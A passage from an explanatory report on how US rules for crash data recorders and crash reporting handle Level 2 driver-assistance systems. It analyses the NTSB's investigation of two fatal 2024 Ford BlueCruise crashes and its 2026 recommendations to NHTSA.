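The last factor clearly varies between companies. A manufacturer has to report a crash only after it has "notice" of it, which can come from any source, including a news story or an unverified claim. The order does not require cars to notify their makers, but Tesla's do. Telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer, was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports and about 74 percent of reports across all manufacturers. Tesla accounted for 95 percent of those telematics-based reports. These figures imply that telematics was the source for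 only about a quarter of the other companies' reports.

Excluding every report that came from telematics lowers Tesla's share from 85 percent to a little over half. This comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the other companies, because Tesla would have learned of some of its telematics crashes by other means. Even so, much of Tesla's lead in the table comes from how it finds out about crashes.

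At the other extreme, Ford's telematics programs did not transmit whether an air bag had deployed, and the company learned of two fatal crashes in 2024 from an online forum and from the NTSB. Of the 35 reports it filed up to December 2025, 16 came from drivers or their representatives, and only two listed telematics as the source. One of those two involved a test of a system still in development, and according to the description of the other, the driver had reported the crash.

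A shortage of Level 2 cars does not explain the low counts for other automakers. The NTSB cites a study by NHTSA and nine automakers other than Tesla, which found that 54 percent of those companies' model year 2023 vehicles had lane centering. Such vehicles also have adaptive cruise control, and the two together make a Level 2 system. The database has no information on how much owners use these systems.

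The NTSB accepted that differences in sensors and performance may explain part of the gap, but thought the gap was too large for them to explain all of it. It concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. The totals therefore don't show whether Tesla's systems crash more or less often per mile than other companies', and a count below ten is not evidence that a system is safe.

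Detecting more crashes would not make the reports complete. A company that lacks some of the required information must supply what it has and explain the gap. If the car did not record whether its Level 2 system was on, the manufacturer may be unable to tell whether it had to report the crash.

### From 5 seconds to 20

While NHTSA was collecting reports under the SGO, it was also revising Part 563. In the FAST Act of 2015, Congress had required the agency to study how long an EDR should record and then set an appropriate period by regulation.

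For the study, researchers at Virginia Tech first examined existing crash records and found that a five-second recording was often too short to capture the start of a driver's evasive steering. It missed the start in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. The researchers then used data from instrumented cars in everyday driving to see how long such maneuvers last. To cover 90 percent of cases, a recorder would need 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes, 6 seconds for road departures and up to 18.6 seconds for intersections, including the approach.

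In June 2022 NHTSA proposed to lengthen the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and to raise the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10. A driver can press and release the brake in less than half a second, so at the old rate the whole action could fall between two readings. NHTSA adopted both changes in December 2024.

The new rule raises the number of readings of each quantity from about 10 (five seconds at 2 a second) to about 200 (20 seconds at 10 a second). The change applies to seven quantities. Every EDR must record speed, accelerator and brake. The rule covers the other four (engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering) only if the EDR stores them. An EDR that stores all seven will go from about 70 readings to about 1,400.

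None of the 1,400 gives the state of a Level 2 system, so investigators at Williston still could not have told Autopilot from ordinary cruise control. The extra time would have helped them, because even a recording triggered only by the impact with the utility pole would have begun before the collision with the trailer. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. The longer recording would have included that moment, but no required data element would have shown that Autopilot had been switched on.

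The NTSB supported the longer recording and considered it practical, but objected that the proposal's scope did not adequately address the "rapidly increasing prevalence of vehicles equipped with L2 systems". It urged NHTSA to carry out the 2017 recommendations as well. Safety groups and insurers also asked for data elements on driver assistance and automated driving.

Carmakers were worried about memory capacity and the deadline. General Motors, which had already extended its own recordings to eight seconds, said that was more than sufficient. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, warned that if the deadline was short, some companies might stop recording optional data, such as the status of driver-assistance systems, to free up memory. Investigators could then have lost some of the automation data that manufacturers were recording voluntarily.

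The trade group also warned that some manufacturers might switch off their EDRs, as Part 563 allows. In 2024 NHTSA said it did not share that concern. It gave companies until September 2027 to comply, twice the lead time it had first proposed, and found no compelling reason for a phase-in.

NHTSA changed its mind on both points after the trade group, SAE International and Fiat Chrysler petitioned it to reconsider. In a final rule of May 18, 2026, it cited the risk that manufacturers would disable their EDRs as a reason for delay. The requirement now applies to 25 percent of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles built from September 2028. That share rises by 25 percentage points a year, reaching 100 percent in September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

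The agency's other reason was the hardware. A crash can cut a car's power, so an EDR needs enough stored energy to finish copying its data to permanent memory, and a longer recording takes longer to copy. Some cars will need larger capacitors, which can mean a new circuit board and housing. NHTSA wanted companies to make these changes when they redesign a model anyway, and estimated that the delay would save them between $36 million and $90 million in total. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the work was mostly minor software changes and a little memory. NHTSA estimated that the cost per vehicle would be $0.87 for software alone and $2.20 for a full hardware upgrade, which suggests that timing was a bigger obstacle than price.

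### The abandoned proposal on automation data

NHTSA briefly planned to add automation data to Part 563. Its fall 2024 regulatory agenda included an item (RIN 2127-AM67) for further data elements that would help assess the safety of vehicles with partial automation. The agency planned to issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for comments before an agency has drafted a rule, so any requirement would have been years away. NHTSA terminated the item and removed it from the agenda in 2025. The NTSB describes these events in its 2026 report but gives no reason for the decision.

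During the 2025–26 rulemaking, a group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for a separate device, a data storage system for automated driving, which keeps time-stamped flags showing whether a human or the machine was driving. NHTSA replied that the request was outside the scope of its proposal and that Congress had asked it only about recording time. It said it would continue to treat EDRs and these devices as distinct systems on separate regulatory tracks.

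NHTSA's newest rulemaking on automated vehicles does not appear to add requirements for data recording. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for safety requirements based on "behavioral competencies", with tests of how well self-driving vehicles perform. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish the rulemaking before the end of President Trump's term. NHTSA is also proposing to drop rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless cars. The article does not mention data recording among these plans.

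A recording requirement for ADS vehicles could still come through the United Nations, where NHTSA is helping to draft a global regulation that may include the storage devices. If the United States votes for the regulation, NHTSA must begin a process to consider adopting it domestically. Neither the UN regulation, which is for ADS, nor the IEEE standard, which covers only Levels 3 to 5, would apply to Level 2 cars.

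## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and the NTSB's new recommendations of 2026

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit stationary cars on highways at night. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on Ford-approved highways while a camera on the steering column tracks their gaze. In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, one of the Fords was doing about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on March 3, the other was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 when it hit a Hyundai Elantra, whose driver had stopped to help a man with a disabled Toyota Prius. Both men died. Neither Ford braked or swerved before impact, and neither driver intervened.

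The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to inattentive drivers who relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Much of the evidence came from three modules in each car and from two telematics programs. Gaps in those data led the Board to make new recommendations.

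### What the Fords recorded

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Air bag module, which contains the EDR | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds, 1 second after, one photograph | Last 5 seconds, 1 second after, one photograph |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds, 1 usable second after, six images |
| "Telematic One" program | About 10 minutes, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
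| "Telematic Two" program | Occasional entries, the last 6 seconds before impact | Occasional entries, the last 23 seconds before impact |

The air bag modules recorded a nearly steady speed, no foot on either pedal and no evasive steering. Ford also had them record two things that Part 563 does not require: whether automatic emergency braking was on and whether it had requested braking. In both crashes, the system was on but had not requested braking. Without the first entry, an investigator could not tell whether the system had detected no hazard or the driver had turned it off.

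The driver-monitoring module logged where the driver was looking five times a second. In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the center screen and one second, split into three short glances, looking at the road. The module's summary still rated him attentive. In Philadelphia, the module recorded the driver looking through the windshield for the full five seconds, but its single photograph showed her holding a dark object that looked like a phone. Investigators later tested a similar Mach-E and found that the system classified looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel as looking through the windshield. Both cases are a reason to keep the underlying gaze data, and ideally an image, as well as the system's assessment of the driver.

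Ford designed its telematics programs to evaluate BlueCruise, not to investigate crashes. Telematic One takes a reading every second on approved highways and uploads the data periodically. Telematic Two sends an entry only when something changes in the driver-monitoring system, and Ford runs it on a random sample of cars. In the San Antonio crash, Telematic Two recorded two alerts telling the driver to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert could have followed either 5 or 8 seconds of looking away, and the program did not record which. After adding the four seconds from the module, the Board could say only that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

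In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise module saved no data about the collision. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason. The NTSB pointed out that the car's hazard lights were flashing afterward, though one module could still have lost power briefly. The Board never found the cause. Part 563 sets requirements for how well EDR data must survive a crash (NHTSA, 2024), but no federal rule covers the BlueCruise module.

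Only that module logged forward collision warnings, so nobody can be certain whether one sounded in San Antonio. The NTSB writes at one point that the warning system began to engage only in Philadelphia, but the San Antonio data cannot confirm this. The driver told Ford he did not recall any alerts, although Telematic Two had logged two.

Neither car was designed to record the status of Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, an optional feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, with a driver-set margin of up to 20 mph. The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of this feature with BlueCruise as a contributing factor in Philadelphia, but no source recorded whether it was on or what speed limit the car had detected. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph. A speed of 72 mph could therefore mean the feature was off, or that it was on and allowing 17 mph over the mapped limit.

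### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module worked as Ford intended and kept two seconds of data from before impact, at five readings a second. At 72 mph, a car covers about 211 feet in two seconds and about 21 feet between readings.

In the first two readings, 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and at least 15 feet to the right. The Elantra was about 209 feet away at the first reading, so the moving vehicle was just beyond it and one lane over. The NTSB concluded that the moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had swerved around the stopped cars and then lost control.

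In the next six readings, the system reported no vehicle as the Ford's distance from the Elantra fell from about 165 feet to about 60 feet. The system first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at 49 feet. That detection had a confidence rating of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module does not log whether the warning sounded.

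These readings are good evidence of why the car did not brake. The driver had not turned off or overridden automatic emergency braking. The system detected the Elantra far too late and with too little confidence. The camera reported no threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone.

The readings do not show whether the Genesis hid the Elantra from the Ford until shortly before the crash. The module stores data only on the vehicle it treats as the one ahead, and by the first reading the Genesis was already in the next lane. It may have changed lanes just before the recording began or a few seconds earlier. From the shape of the road, the NTSB calculated that a driver with a clear view could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, or for about five seconds at the Ford's speed. If the Genesis blocked that view until shortly before the crash, even a sober and attentive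 driver would have had much less time to react.

The images add little, because the module saved only one a second, at 120 by 160 pixels. The first, from two seconds before impact, shows distant lights or reflectors. The second shows the Elantra about 100 feet away with what looks like a person beside it. Investigators could not tell whether the Elantra's tail lights were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights.

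The Board still concluded that the driver had an adequate opportunity to respond. It relied on the sight line, the Elantra's apparently lit rear lights, and the Genesis's swerve, which was a warning of a hazard. It also calculated that she would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view at 45 mph, but that figure assumes no vehicle blocked her view, which the data cannot confirm. In San Antonio, where there was no BlueCruise data, the Board ruled out that the Honda had been hidden from the driver's view. It based this mainly on the account of another motorist, who had steered around the Honda an estimated 5 to 15 seconds before the crash.

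### Why investigators needed Ford

Police in both cases removed the Ford's air bag module and read the data themselves. Both drivers told police that the car's automation was on, but police could not check this from the EDR, which had no entry for BlueCruise.

The other sources could confirm whether BlueCruise was engaged, but only with Ford's help. Ford retrieved and decrypted the data from the BlueCruise module. For the driver-monitoring module, it also needed a tool from the supplier that is not commercially available. That module saves data only while BlueCruise is engaged, so a crash record in it would show that the system was on, but an investigator could not check for one without the tool. The telematics data were on Ford's servers.

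According to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined without Ford's support whether BlueCruise was on. Ford was a party to both investigations, and the Board does not accuse it of withholding anything. But the NTSB does not investigate most crashes, and in those cases police have no party system for getting help from a manufacturer's engineers. The Board became involved in the Philadelphia case because a Pennsylvania state police officer contacted it a month after the crash to ask whether it had experience with BlueCruise.

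### How Ford learned of the crashes

Both crashes met NHTSA's criteria for a report under the SGO, but Ford did not know about them at first. It learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, 13 days later, because the driver had posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. Ford obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day. It learned of the Philadelphia crash on April 4, 32 days later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company for details.

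Telematic One and Telematic Two did not transmit whether an air bag had deployed. A third Ford program, which collects data on 911 Assist, came closer to detecting the Philadelphia crash. 911 Assist calls emergency services through the driver's phone after a crash. The car began a call about two seconds after impact and completed it about seven minutes later, after several attempts. The operator would have heard a recorded message saying that the air bags had deployed. The NTSB could not confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services received the call, and Ford said it might have gone to a center across the state border in New Jersey.

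The crash data that 911 Assist sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. However, Telematic Two had logged BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact, within the SGO's 30-second window. Ford seems to have had both facts that made the crash reportable, but in separate programs that it had not designed to work together. No rule required Ford to connect these data or even to collect them. In San Antonio, 911 Assist made no call, probably because the feature is off by default and the driver had not enabled it.

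### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

The Board's report on the two crashes is dated March 31, 2026. In letters of April 14, NTSB (2026) sent the resulting recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. Two of those addressed to NHTSA concern data:

- **H-26-2** asks NHTSA to require telematics in new passenger vehicles capable of Level 2 driving, so that the manufacturer learns of crashes that meet the SGO's reporting criteria.
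- **H-26-3** asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that all such vehicles record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or refused to activate, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in the Level 2 system or related safety features.

The Board replaced H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40 with H-26-3 and classified the three older recommendations "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded". It classified H-26-3 "Open—Unacceptable Response" from the start, instead of the usual "Open—Await Response", apparently because it saw the new recommendation as a continuation of requests that NHTSA had already failed to meet.

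H-26-3 is easier for NHTSA to act on than the 2017 recommendations. In it, the NTSB names the regulation to amend, lists the minimum data and asks for a requirement rather than a benchmark.

| Demand | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Control status, and the frequency and duration of control actions | Level 2 availability, engagement, refusals, alerts and faults |
| Access | Data "readily available" to at least the NTSB and NHTSA | Not mentioned, but Part 563 has retrieval rules |
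| Crash reporting | Standard format, with mandatory reports of incidents and crashes | Telematics to tell manufacturers of crashes the SGO covers |
| Exposure | Miles driven with the systems on | Not mentioned |

The two new data recommendations cover fewer vehicles than the 2017 requests because they are limited to passenger vehicles capable of Level 2. They exclude cars that have automatic emergency braking but no Level 2 system, and robotaxis that have only an ADS. The focus is understandable because the Board's recent evidence comes from Level 2 crashes, but closing the old recommendations removed its broader request.

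The Board also dropped its request for data on miles driven, without giving a reason. If H-26-2 worked, counts of reported crashes would depend less on the quality of each company's telematics, but without mileage data they still couldn't be converted into crash rates.

Dropping the access clause probably matters less. If NHTSA added Level 2 data to the elements in Part 563, the commercial reading tool that the rule already requires should be able to read that data too. Police could then check whether BlueCruise was on, whereas the 2017 clause guaranteed access only to two federal agencies. The omission is still a little odd, because the Board cited investigators' lack of ready access to data as one reason for closing H-17-40 as unacceptable. Part 563 would also not provide access to data stored elsewhere, such as the driver-monitoring photographs or Ford's telematics.

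### How much the new recommendations would have helped

Part 563 will eventually require EDRs to record the 20 seconds before a crash. If the EDRs in both crashes had recorded the items in H-26-3 for that long, police could have seen that BlueCruise was on. They would also have seen the San Antonio alert 8 seconds before impact, but not the alerts 29 seconds before that crash and 26 seconds before the one in Philadelphia. A 20-second recording is also shorter than the SGO's 30-second window. If a driver switched BlueCruise off 25 seconds before a crash, Ford might have to report the crash, but the EDR would not show that the system had been on.

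The Board's minimum list does not include where the driver was looking or which objects the sensors detected. The data required by H-26-3 alone would therefore not have shown the San Antonio driver's short glances or established when the Genesis changed lanes. NHTSA could add such data, but recording more elements would require more memory and more agreement among manufacturers about what each element means.

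H-26-2 also has practical difficulties. Ford owners can opt out of data sharing and keep using BlueCruise, and the recommendation does not specify whether mandatory crash notices would override that choice. A car that is badly damaged or has no signal may also fail to send a notice. Much of the technology already exists, however. The NTSB notes that 16 automakers offer free automatic crash notification on at least some 2024 models in the United States, and that the European Union has required it since 2018. Those systems alert emergency services, so manufacturers would have to make them notify the manufacturer as well and record whether the Level 2 system was on.

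The Board's two recommendations to Ford concern driver monitoring, automatic emergency braking and speed. They do not ask the company to change how it records or transmits crash data, although Ford could lengthen the BlueCruise module's two-second recording, or transmit notice of air bag deployments, without waiting for a federal rule.

### The European rule and NHTSA's response

The NTSB called inaction by NHTSA and the Department "alarming" because the European Union already requires carmakers to record much of this information. According to the Board, the EU has required EDRs in new passenger car models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. The EDRs must record the state and activation of safety and accident-avoidance systems as well as basic data such as speed.

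The EU rule does not mention partial automation, but the Board reasoned that it effectively captures Level 2 use because it covers both adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering. Those records should show that a Level 2 system was on, though not necessarily whether it was in a hands-free mode. The rule is also evidence that a recording requirement is practical, since companies that sell cars in both the United States and Europe already have to comply with it in Europe. The planned United Nations rules for ADS vehicles are a less useful comparison.

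The NTSB asked NHTSA to reply to the new recommendations within 90 days, by July 13, 2026. No reply appears to be public. On May 18, NHTSA amended Part 563 to delay the longer recordings, but did not add Level 2 data. An undated list of open NTSB recommendations on NHTSA's website still includes the three from 2017 and omits both replacements, but its newest entries date from January 2024, so it does not show the agency's current position.
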